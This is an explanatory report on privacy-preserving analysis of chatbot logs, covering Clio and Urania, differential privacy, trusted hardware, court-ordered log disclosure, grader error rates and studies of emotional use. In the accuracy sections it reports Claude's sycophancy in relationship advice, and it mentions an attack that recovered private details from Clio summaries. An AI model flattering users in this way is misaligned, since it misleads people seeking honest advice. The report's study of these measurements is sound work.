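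Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their simplified version of Clio on a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Topic overlap in the table is the share of topics in the simplified Clio's summaries that Urania's summaries also captured. The total ε includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| ε for clustering | ε for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
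| No noise | No noise | No guarantee | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 |

Even the strictest setting, a total of 5, is loose compared with the counting example, because it permits a ratio of about 148 (e⁵). At a total of 17, the permitted ratio is about 24 million. Urania therefore lost most of the topics before it reached a strong guarantee. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 across the four private settings, largely because the noisy clustering put many centres where there were few or no conversations.

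The losses were also uneven. Between the two loosest settings, the number of summaries fell by only 11% but topic overlap fell by 36%, so some kinds of conversation probably disappeared first, though the researchers could not tell which. This is a serious drawback for a developer looking for an uncommon harm, who can't tell whether a cluster is missing because it was lost or because the problem doesn't exist.

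When a language model compared pairs of summaries, it preferred Urania's to the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of cases. I would give this little weight, because a model that scored the summaries separately gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed that conversation under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

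Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's answers were correct at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The theorem guarantees almost nothing at such values, so the improvement came from the noise itself, which sometimes put an unrelated disease into the description. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both the attack paper and the Urania paper, so this is not an independent comparison.

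### Hardware that keeps the operator out

Urania protects people from the readers of a report, but the company that runs it still holds every conversation. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that also tries to keep out the company. It relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the machine's operator can't read it. The hardware also produces evidence of which program is running inside.

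A user's device encrypts the data before uploading it and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, which also runs inside protected hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. One of them can run a language model on each upload separately, for example to classify a transcript. Another counts the answers and adds noise, and only the noisy totals leave the hardware. The policy fixes ε and δ and limits how often the system may reuse an upload. Google publishes the source code and records the approved programs in a public log, so outsiders can check what the system can do with the data.

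Cheu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. An operator might learn something from the length of encrypted files, the timing of programs or their patterns of memory access. Users have to trust that the chip maker is not colluding with the operator. The differential privacy also covers a single upload, so it gives weaker protection to a person who sends many.

Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, present the system as a way to study AI features that run on people's own devices. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026), a summary of a later Google post, Google has used this kind of protected counting in its Pixel Recorder app and has a related use in measuring how well safety filters on Android phones catch real threats. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*,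 propose running generative models inside protected hardware for several parties at once, with controls on what the output can reveal.

Privacy is harder to protect with a chatbot in a data centre than with a phone app, because the provider's servers normally handle the conversation in readable form to answer it, and often keep a copy. Privacy-preserving analysis of that copy does not protect the copy itself.

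### Courts can demand the stored conversations

Courts can also order a company to hand over the original conversations, as OpenAI's dispute with news publishers shows. The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and asked for ChatGPT logs to see what the system produces. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, the publishers first wanted 120 million logs, then agreed to OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search those and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. A magistrate judge rejected that proposal, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

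The judge accepted that users have a sincere interest in privacy but found it adequately protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting how the parties may use the material. He also noted that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped. *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance obligeant OpenAI* (2026) reports that each log is a whole conversation, which OpenAI compared to overhearing an entire private discussion instead of a five-second snippet. A published cluster title reveals far less than such a log, even one with the names removed.

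The publishers suing OpenAI claim that it redacted the sample of chat logs so heavily that the sample was unusable, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million de-identified conversations for its own use. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs. These are accusations by one side in a lawsuit, but they show a conflict that a provider can face. Deleting logs protects users but may destroy evidence that a court has ordered the provider to keep.

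People can also read conversations for purposes unrelated to aggregate analysis. In a separate proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

A provider can protect stored conversations from a demand to hand them over only by keeping fewer of them in readable form. In Google's hardware system, the key service erases old decryption keys on a schedule. After that, nobody can read the uploads, though outsiders can't verify that the service keeps to the schedule. A chatbot provider that did the same would have less to hand over, but it couldn't use the old conversations to answer questions that came up later.

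## What do privacy rules prevent researchers from learning?

Deleting old conversations also destroys the record of how people's use of an assistant has changed. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they studied whether risky conversations with Claude were becoming more common. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited period, so they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. Signs of distress or crisis among users became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether users had become more willing to talk about their troubles or whether different people had started leaving ratings. Following the same people would help separate these explanations, but Anthropic's research tool does not link conversations from the same person.

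### Dependence spread over many conversations

Suppose 1,000 people each talk to an assistant about their loneliness ten times in January. By June, 900 of them have cut back to eight conversations a month and the other 100 have gone up to 28. An analyst who counts conversations finds 10,000 from 1,000 accounts in both months. These totals don't show that 100 people have nearly tripled their use.

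Reading each transcript more carefully reveals only a little more about patterns that span several chats. Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate every conversation for reliance, and they describe severe cases in which people asked for guidance across 40 to more than 300 exchanges and said they could not decide things alone. Someone who asked the same 300 questions in 300 new chats would look like 300 people with one small question each. The researchers acknowledge that they often could not judge whether a user had acted on Claude's advice without seeing other conversations. They could detect actual harm only when the user mentioned it in the same chat, so they treat their rates of it as a likely lower bound.

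Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined 131,484 emotional or personal conversations, but it also had no data over time and did not analyze individual users. Anthropic says this makes emotional dependence difficult to study. The study measured, among other things, whether a user's language became more positive from the start to the end of a conversation. If a man cheered up in every chat but could no longer get through an evening without one, each chat would still count as a good result.

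Linking each user's conversations in that sample would not have helped much. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports an average of at most 1.15 conversations per user in each category. The figure is good evidence for Anthropic's point that a few heavy users did not drive the results, but it also means that the sample contained almost no personal histories. To get those, researchers would have to sample people and include all of each person's conversations.

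Anthropic has a privacy reason for avoiding longitudinal research, which follows people over time. In its 2026 threat model, the company argues that combining several studies wouldn't help an attacker identify anyone, because each study uses its own random sample and dates. It says it would revisit that argument if it supported longitudinal research.

Researchers can instead compare people by the age of their accounts, which requires no chat history. PPC Land (2026) describes an Anthropic analysis in which people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, even after adjustment for task, model and country. But the six-month group leaves out people who quit earlier, including those who quit because their conversations went badly.

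### Rare harms and minimum cluster sizes

Suppose that in one conversation in 100,000 an assistant encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume that Sharma and colleagues assume for their own estimates, that would happen 1,000 times a day. A sample of one million conversations would contain about ten cases. If the tool deletes clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the cut-off that Annamalai and colleagues give as an example, ten cases cannot form a cluster that survives. With a minimum size m and a frequency p, the sample needs at least

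N = m / p = 50 / 0.00001 = 5,000,000 conversations

That figure is optimistic. A sample of five million contains 50 cases on average, but has about a 48% chance of containing fewer. A 95% chance of reaching 50 requires a sample of about 6.2 million. The calculation also assumes that every case lands in the same cluster. If k-means splits the cases evenly among four clusters, the required sample rises to 20 million. Anthropic plans a higher minimum for future studies, which would also increase the required sample. If the minimum were 200 conversations, even a single cluster would require a sample of 20 million.

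The ten cases in the smaller sample would still be in the data, but k-means might group them with 390 ordinary questions about side effects, and the cluster's title would describe the ordinary questions. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities. The minimum number of accounts excludes any cluster that comes from one distressed person, however many conversations it contains.

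Analysts who already suspect a problem can look for it directly instead of waiting for a cluster to appear. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice in 0.018% of 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. But Anthropic also suppresses overlaps between categories when they contain too few users. If those 270 cases were spread evenly over ten topics, each topic would have 27, and a minimum of 50 would hide all ten. The developer would know that the harm exists but not which topics it occurs in. Knowing the topic matters for training because Anthropic traced Claude's sycophancy to user pushback only after finding that it was concentrated in relationship advice.

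Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme case and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. Anthropic's safety runs have no minimum cluster sizes, but they look for accounts that break the company's rules, which would not include a user who is slowly losing confidence in her own judgement.

### Contribution caps and heavy users

Differential privacy adds random noise to published results to limit how much one person's data can change them. When it protects whole users rather than single conversations, the noise has to hide everything a person contributed, and some people contribute thousands of conversations. Designers therefore cap the number of conversations the system uses from each person. For a simple count with a cap of C, the standard deviation of the noise is roughly 1.4 × C/ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy, so a lower cap means less noise.

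The cap removes data very unevenly. If 9,900 of 10,000 users have five conversations a month and the other 100 have 300, the heavy users produce 30,000 of the 79,500 conversations, or 38%. A cap of ten per user keeps all of the ordinary users' conversations but discards 97% of the heavy users', whose share of the remaining data falls to 2%.

Suppose heavy users express distress about being without the assistant in 10% of their conversations, and everyone else does so in 0.1% of theirs. The true overall rate is 3.8%, but the cap lowers the measured rate to 0.3%, even before the system adds any noise.

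A cap of 300 would keep all the conversations, but at ε = 1 it would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 14 to about 424, enough to obscure any topic with only a few hundred conversations.

Counting people avoids much of this trade-off. A program could use all of each user's conversations to check whether their activity has doubled since January, then count the users for whom it has. Each person changes the total by at most one, however much they write, so the noise stays at about 1.4 even though the program uses heavy users' full histories. The system has to link each person's conversations internally to do this.

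Nobody has settled whether heavy users are the most at risk. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 2026 panel of Claude users showed no sign of lower wellbeing, even among the heaviest 1% of users. The panel had 2,192 volunteers, so that 1% would be about 22 people, too few to rule out much.

### Who is missing from the analyses

Tamkin and colleagues left out customers on Anthropic's business plans and everyone who reaches Claude through its API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. The 2026 pilot with outside researchers left them out too. With these exclusions, a study of lost skills would miss a bookkeeper who uses Claude on her employer's plan, and a study of emotional dependence would miss someone who spends his evenings with a companionship app built on the API.

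The June 2026 report of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude for work, gives separate results for Anthropic's own API (Anthropic, 2026). Safety investigations also cover some API traffic, but not traffic from organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data.

Surveys don't fill the gap, because Anthropic offers its automated interview tool to people on its Free, Pro and Max plans but not to its commercial customers. The Decoder points out that this probably skewed one survey, in which Claude users mentioned new abilities slightly more often than faster work. People who choose an assistant for their own projects are more likely to mention new abilities than employees who received one for an existing job.

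Other people are missing from the data because of their privacy choices. For the pilot, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These conversations came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. OpenAI's large usage study left out deleted chats and users who had opted out of training.

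A bigger sample can't correct for missing users. Suppose 20% of users are missing and 2% of the rest show some problem. The true rate could be anywhere from 1.6%, if none of the missing users have the problem, to 21.6%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but data from the other 80% can't show where in that range the true rate lies. Researchers can't assume that the missing users also have a 2% rate, because someone who deletes a chat about suicidal thoughts may well differ from someone who keeps a chat about a recipe.

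### Panels, donated chats and sealed analysis

Researchers can recruit a panel of users who answer surveys and consent to having their answers matched with their chatbot usage. Researchers can ask these participants how they are doing, which transcripts don't reliably show, and ask again later.

Panel results depend on who agrees to take part and who stays. Diario TI's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that participants in Anthropic's 2026 panel were paid volunteers, that heavy and paying users were over-represented, and that only 28% completed the second survey six months later. People who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, and some of them may have cut down because it was harming them. Panels are also too small to study rare problems. This one began with 2,192 participants, so a problem that affects 1 user in 1,000 would appear in about two of them.

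Data donation gives outside researchers the conversations themselves, as in the study of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Donors can hand over months of linked chats, and researchers can read them to check whether an automated grader was right. But donors can remove embarrassing chats first, and people who are ashamed of how much they use an assistant may not volunteer. The chats also contain other people's secrets. If Ewa donated hers, a stranger could read about Tomasz's epilepsy without his consent.

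Public collections of chats have their own biases. WildChat contains conversations from people who were offered free access to chatbots, and Anthropic found that it leans towards casual and creative use. During the pilot, some research questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

A third remedy is to link conversations inside a sealed system on the provider's servers and release only totals for large groups. This could cover heavy users and people who would never join a panel. OpenAI did something similar when it matched automated labels for voice-mode users to their survey answers.

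Anthropic's pilot with outside groups shows some of the practical difficulties, although it did not follow people over time. The company found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Anthropic's own teams rewrite their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because every new set of results needed another privacy review. Badly worded questions were hard to spot because nobody could read the underlying chats. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the University of Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

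Linking would also create privacy risks. Six months of one person's topics are much more distinctive than a single chat, and a court could demand the joined record if the provider stores it. The provider could limit these risks by keeping only a running tally for each user and deleting it when the study ends.

Tamkin and colleagues take their permission from Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to analyse aggregated and anonymised conversations. This is fairly easy to justify when the output is a count of common topics, because the count exposes nobody if the safeguards work, and asking every user for consent would bring back the selection problem that weakens panels.

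Informed consent to research normally means that people know what a study is about and can refuse to join. Few people who accept a privacy policy expect the company to examine whether they are becoming dependent on its product. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find even Clio invasive, and they respond by being open about how it works, which helps people object but doesn't show that they consented.

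Anthropic's interview studies come much closer to informed consent. Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude usage and analyse their answers from several studies together. A study that links months of someone's chats to judge their mental state needs at least that much explanation and a chance to refuse before it starts, even if only totals leave the server. If the provider also published how many people refused, readers could work out how much the missing users might change the result.

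## How accurate are the counts, and who can check them?

Even a sample that leaves nobody out gives wrong percentages if Claude miscategorizes conversations. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio for such errors on invented conversations with known topics and on real conversations that they read themselves.

### Clio's accuracy on topics

For the main test, the researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as "financial planning and investment". Claude split each one into narrower topics, wrote opening messages in 15 languages, and continued them into 19,476 conversations. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the categories, then assigned each cluster to the category that fitted best. It put 94% of the conversations in the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

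Accuracy was highest in English (95.4%), Ukrainian (95.2%) and Spanish (95.0%), and lowest in Turkish (93.5%) and Georgian (92.7%). With about 1,300 conversations per language, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so chance could explain most of these differences. The test did not include Polish, the language Ewa used in the bakery example. Claude produced the test's Georgian and Armenian text, which probably contains less slang and fewer typing mistakes than real users' messages.

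Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the invented conversations, and partly to overlapping categories. For example, a chat about a miracle cure could count as a conspiracy theory or as pseudoscience.

Reviewers read 200 transcripts of real conversations alongside Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The inaccurate ones usually left out some of the requests in a long conversation, and Claude tended to keep the more harmful requests. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

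These are good results for counting common topics, but the main test used roughly equal numbers of conversations in each category, which hides some of the effect of errors on totals. If 6% of the conversations in each category are misclassified and spread evenly over the other 19, each category gains about as many as it loses and still shows about 5%. A rare category would gain far more than it loses, so a topic with a true share of 0.1% would show up at about 0.41%.

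### Judgements about behaviour and feelings

The topic of a conversation is usually clear from its text, but sycophancy often isn't. If Ewa asks whether her message to Tomasz is kind and Claude says yes, the answer is sycophantic only if the message is unkind, and two careful readers might disagree about that. Emotional dependence is even harder to judge, because "I don't know what I'd do without you" can be a joke, a thank-you or a confession.

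In its guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic says that the 2024 accuracy figures cover only topics, and that nobody should cite them for questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state. The 2024 paper also tested one judgement beyond topic. Claude and the researchers each rated the 200 real conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84. This shows that they ordered the conversations similarly, but not that they agreed on how many exceeded a given level of concern. If Claude rated nearly every conversation a point too high, the correlation could be just as strong while the number of 4s and 5s grew.

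Later studies also checked their labels against human ones. For its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with those of human raters, including labels for whether Claude had pushed back against the user. The raters read only conversations from users who had opted in, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug, and who may not write like other users. According to the newsletter theslowai, the graders that Sharma and colleagues used to study disempowerment had more than 95% agreement with human labels.

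Checking labels against something other than a reader's opinion is more convincing. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic compared the grader's labels with automatic logs of lines added and deleted. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code had logged code changes. Labels for whether a person has become dependent on a chatbot can't be checked this way, because no such log records it.

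Overall agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy when the behavior being counted is rare. If a harm occurs in 1 conversation in 1,300, a grader that labeled every conversation "no" would match perfect human labels on 99.9% of a random sample.

### Counting rare problems

Sensitivity and specificity describe a yes-or-no grader better than overall agreement does. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of all other conversations that it does not flag.

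If 1.3 million conversations include 1,000 cases of some harm, a grader with 90% sensitivity finds 900 of them. With 99.9% specificity, it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 1,299,000, or 1,299 conversations. Only 900 of the 2,199 flagged conversations, or 41%, are real cases. The uncorrected rate is 0.17%, more than twice the true rate of 0.077%.

Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this. If p is the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, the grader flags a share of conversations

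q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term is the real cases it catches and the second is the false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

With the numbers above, p = (0.00169 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), which comes back to 0.077%. The answer depends heavily on the specificity, though. Suppose the grader's specificity really is 99.9%, but the analyst has estimated it slightly wrong:

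| Specificity the analyst assumes | Corrected rate | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.132% | 1 in 755 |
| 99.90% (correct) | 0.077% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 99.85% | 0.021% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 99.80% | −0.034% | Impossible |

Errors of 0.05 points in either direction produce estimates that differ by a factor of six. The sensitivity matters much less here. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would give an estimate of 0.087%.

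Estimating specificity precisely takes a very large number of human labels. A reviewer who reads 200 harmless conversations and finds no false alarms can conclude only that specificity is probably above 98.5%. Narrowing the estimate to within 0.02 percentage points would require people to read about 100,000 harmless conversations, which is the kind of work the tool is meant to avoid. Even then, the corrected rate could still be anywhere from 0.055% to 0.099%.

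Reviewers could instead read only a sample of the flagged conversations. From 300, they could estimate that 41% of the flagged conversations are real cases, give or take about 6 points, which would remove most of the uncertainty about false alarms. But these are the conversations that users would least like a stranger to read. Reviewers also couldn't tell from this sample how many cases the grader missed, because those are among the unflagged conversations, at a rate of about 1 in 13,000.

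The raw rate limits how common false alarms can be. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 cases. Even if every case was a false alarm, their method's specificity on that question would be at least 99.98%. The rate doesn't show how many of the cases were real.

For training, the change in a rate may matter more than its level, and errors distort both. If a new model halved the true rate in the example, the raw rate would fall by only a fifth, from 0.169% to 0.135%, and a developer might conclude that the fix had barely worked. These figures also assume that the grader makes the same mistakes with both models. If, for example, the new model apologises more and the grader treats apologies as a sign of harm, the raw rate could rise while the true rate falls.

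Common behaviours are easier to measure, but grading errors can still distort their counts. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations and 9% of personal guidance conversations overall. If the grader caught 90% of sycophantic conversations and correctly cleared 95% of the rest, the true rates would be about 23.5% and 4.7%. Relationship advice would then stand out even more than the published figures suggest, because the overall rate would fall by nearly half while the relationship rate would barely change.

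### What the outside researchers found

In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, groups from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR each received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes no AI company had previously allowed public, independent studies of this kind.

The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information, and research accuracy. The accuracy ground is the easiest to abuse, since a company could call an unwelcome finding inaccurate. Anthropic says it requested corrections only to descriptions of how the tool worked. It also altered or removed some open-ended categories, which covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study, and told the researchers why.

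*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford group's full paper (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports that the user led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations. Friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, appeared in 49.7%, and in most of those the user actively tried to fix it. The paper also reports that 56% of "assessable" conversations involved consequential work, such as tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo.

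The 56% figure covers only assessable conversations, and 34% of conversations contained no task to assess. It therefore comes to about 37% of all conversations, yet Anthropic's summary of the study says "over half of Claude conversations". Similarly, the paper's abstract says that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations, but the graders had first excluded the roughly 30% in which nobody was trying to learn anything. The 117,544 teaching conversations are 47% of the whole sample. Readers can find errors like these because the counts are public.

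People who see only the counts can't check the labels behind them. To develop each question, Shao and colleagues labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with Claude Haiku 4.5's, which matched 56% of the time. They then reworded the questions until the model matched their answers on all of the sampled conversations. Even on fresh conversations, ten correct answers out of ten would show only that accuracy was probably above 74%, and this result is weaker evidence because the questions were reworded to fit the same conversations.

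A further test on 10,000 WildChat conversations measured how evenly the answers were spread across the categories, on a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (all answers equally common). The score was 0.75 for the question about how consequential a task was. This test can detect a grader that always gives the same answer, but not one that gives wrong answers, since a grader that picked at random would score close to 1.

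According to Anthropic's page, the Oxford and METR papers were still unfinished in early December 2026. Oxford's early results link Claude's behaviour to how users feel. For example, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. But Claude rated both its own behaviour and the user's from the same transcript, so a friendly tone anywhere in the text could have raised both ratings.

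METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used transcripts from seven METR staff to compare how long tasks took in Claude Code with Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. The sample included work from before and after a model release, and the preliminary finding is that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, though only 34 such times were available. The correlation supports comparisons between tasks, but it would be just as strong if every estimate were double the true time, and the savings would then be badly inflated. METR warned that the method probably overstates the gains.

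*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found contrary evidence using five model upgrades in Claude Code and a 19-day suspension of one model, Fable 5, as natural experiments. Benchmark gains of 5 to 18 points were not accompanied by an increase in the amount of work developers kept. Both results could be true, since people can finish tasks faster without keeping more code. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat estimated hours as a measure of output.

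### Questions that worked on WildChat and failed on Claude

The partnerships began in February 2026, and the Stanford paper came out in November. Much of the difficulty was in wording the questions, which the outside groups could refine only on WildChat.

A question can produce inaccurate results if it forces an answer. Anthropic gives a made-up example in which a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running. Someone who wants book recommendations might be put in a category of people who dislike running, because reading is a stationary hobby. Questions about harm are especially prone to this problem. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will find a fault in every one.

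The tool also prompts Claude to prefer cluster descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, which makes the problem worse. Anthropic says ordinary legal guidance can be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". It strongly advises against using open-ended clusters to measure harm.

A question can also work on one set of conversations and fail on another, because a grader's error rate depends on the topic. Suppose a grader mistakes blunt follow-up questions about contracts for frustration in 10% of legal conversations, and makes no other mistakes. If legal conversations are 2% of the test set and 20% of real traffic, false alarms rise from 0.2% to 2% of all conversations. A researcher who checks ten test conversations has an 82% chance of seeing no legal ones. This can happen with WildChat, because its mix of topics differs from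 Claude's. For example, it contains many requests for image-generation prompts.

Nobody could open the Claude conversations, so the main check on the answers was that Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before sharing it. This review can catch descriptions that look odd, as it may have done with the Oxford question that Anthropic withheld. It would probably have missed a description that was wrong but plausible.

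### What outsiders can check

The pilot let researchers choose what to ask about real Claude traffic, and Anthropic has published the exact results they received, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. But access is still by invitation, and Anthropic picked groups it already knew, ran the tool itself, and made the final decision on what to share.

Anyone can read a public dataset such as WildChat, label it by hand and measure how often a grader is wrong, without asking a company's permission. But the pilot showed that these error rates may not carry over to Claude's users.

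Closer access to a company doesn't guarantee that the public can check the findings either. METR also spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic for a separate study of how fast its models are improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff, but Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like.

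Legal rights could make access less dependent on a company's goodwill. Under EU data protection law, people can obtain a copy of their own data and pass it to researchers. Researchers can then read the conversations, but only those of volunteers. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Lawmakers wrote it with social media and web search in mind, so it covers a chatbot only if regulators classify the chatbot as one of those services.

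To judge accuracy, researchers with a right to data would need the grader's error rates on the same kind of traffic as well as the totals. With totals alone, they would be in the same position as the Stanford group. A provider could supply the error rates by asking some users to let outsiders read their conversations, running the grader on those conversations with the exact wording used in the study, and publishing how often it disagreed with the human readers. A few thousand such conversations would be enough to test a figure like the 25% for sycophancy in relationship advice, but far too few for a harm that occurs once in 1,300 conversations.

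## What have large studies of real conversations found about emotional use?

A few percent of conversations with general-purpose assistants are about feelings and relationships, which is enough to count fairly reliably. Signs of crisis or emotional dependence are far rarer, and a small number of users seem to produce a large share of them.

### How common emotional conversations are

Anthropic began its 2025 study with about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans. It counted a conversation as "affective" if the user talked to Claude personally because of an emotional or psychological need, such as for relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay. It excluded requests to write stories or blog posts, and roleplay with fewer than four messages from the user. This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and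 roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Romantic or sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1%, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it.

Most of the 2.9% was interpersonal advice and coaching, and coaching included job-search strategy. The counselling category also covered mental health professionals drafting clinical paperwork. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many users are in distress.

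Chatterji and colleagues' *How People Use ChatGPT* has similar numbers for ChatGPT between May 2024 and June 2025. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. But the classifier assigned each message only one of 24 topics, so a frightened question about a lump could be counted under health, and a plea for help with a letter to an ex-wife under personal writing.

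The same study sorted messages by what the user wanted. In 49% of messages the user wanted information or advice, and in 40% they wanted a task done. The remaining 11% were labeled "Expressing", which meant the user wanted neither. That category includes both "Thanks, that's great" and a confession of loneliness, so the 11% doesn't measure emotional use either.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a different definition in their *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study of donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They counted a conversation as Expressing if most of the user's messages shared emotions, statements or reflections. Across 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people between December 2022 and February 2026, the share of these conversations rose from a few percent in the early months to roughly a fifth by the end. Among 449 people with long histories, the share grew by an average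 of 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three, so new users don't explain the rise. The donors were paid online gig workers, so the level may be different for other users.

One of the two authors then read 100 Expressing conversations from each country. Nearly all also contained a request. One user listed symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does, and another described a long-distance relationship and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Any system that classifies each conversation as either expressing a feeling or requesting a task will miss much emotional use.

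Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) ranks the topics of 37.5 million conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025) says the conversations took place from January to September 2025. Relationship conversations peaked on Valentine's Day, but Microsoft AI plots their daily rank among topics, which can't be converted into a percentage of conversations. According to Axios, the researchers found that people treated Copilot as a productivity tool on desktops and more as a conversational partner on phones. Health was the top subject on phones, and *Health Check*, by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, followed this up by analyzing more than half a million health and wellbeing conversations from January 2026.

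### Signs of crisis and dependence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimates how often three kinds of warning sign appear.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

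The suicide figure for users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added to get a total.

ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so these small percentages represent a lot of people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives weekly figures of about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicide. These are classifier flags, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that small changes in method could shift the rates considerably, and says it accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases.

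OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but does not update the earlier percentages. Multiplying the old percentages by the new user count would assume that the percentages had stayed the same, but OpenAI had since retrained the model to respond differently to the users they describe.

### Counting messages, conversations or people

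Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a month, and 100 of the 10,000 conversations, or 1%, are emotional. If each of the 100 comes from a different person, they involve 10% of users. If ten people had all of them, they involve only 1% of users. In general,

share of users = p × n / k

where p is the share of conversations that are emotional, n is the average number of conversations per user, and k is the average number of emotional conversations among users who had at least one. The first case gives 1% × 10 / 1 = 10%, and the second gives 1% × 10 / 10 = 1%. Anthropic's 2.9% is a value of p. Turning it into a share of Claude's users would require k, which nobody can calculate without linking each person's conversations.

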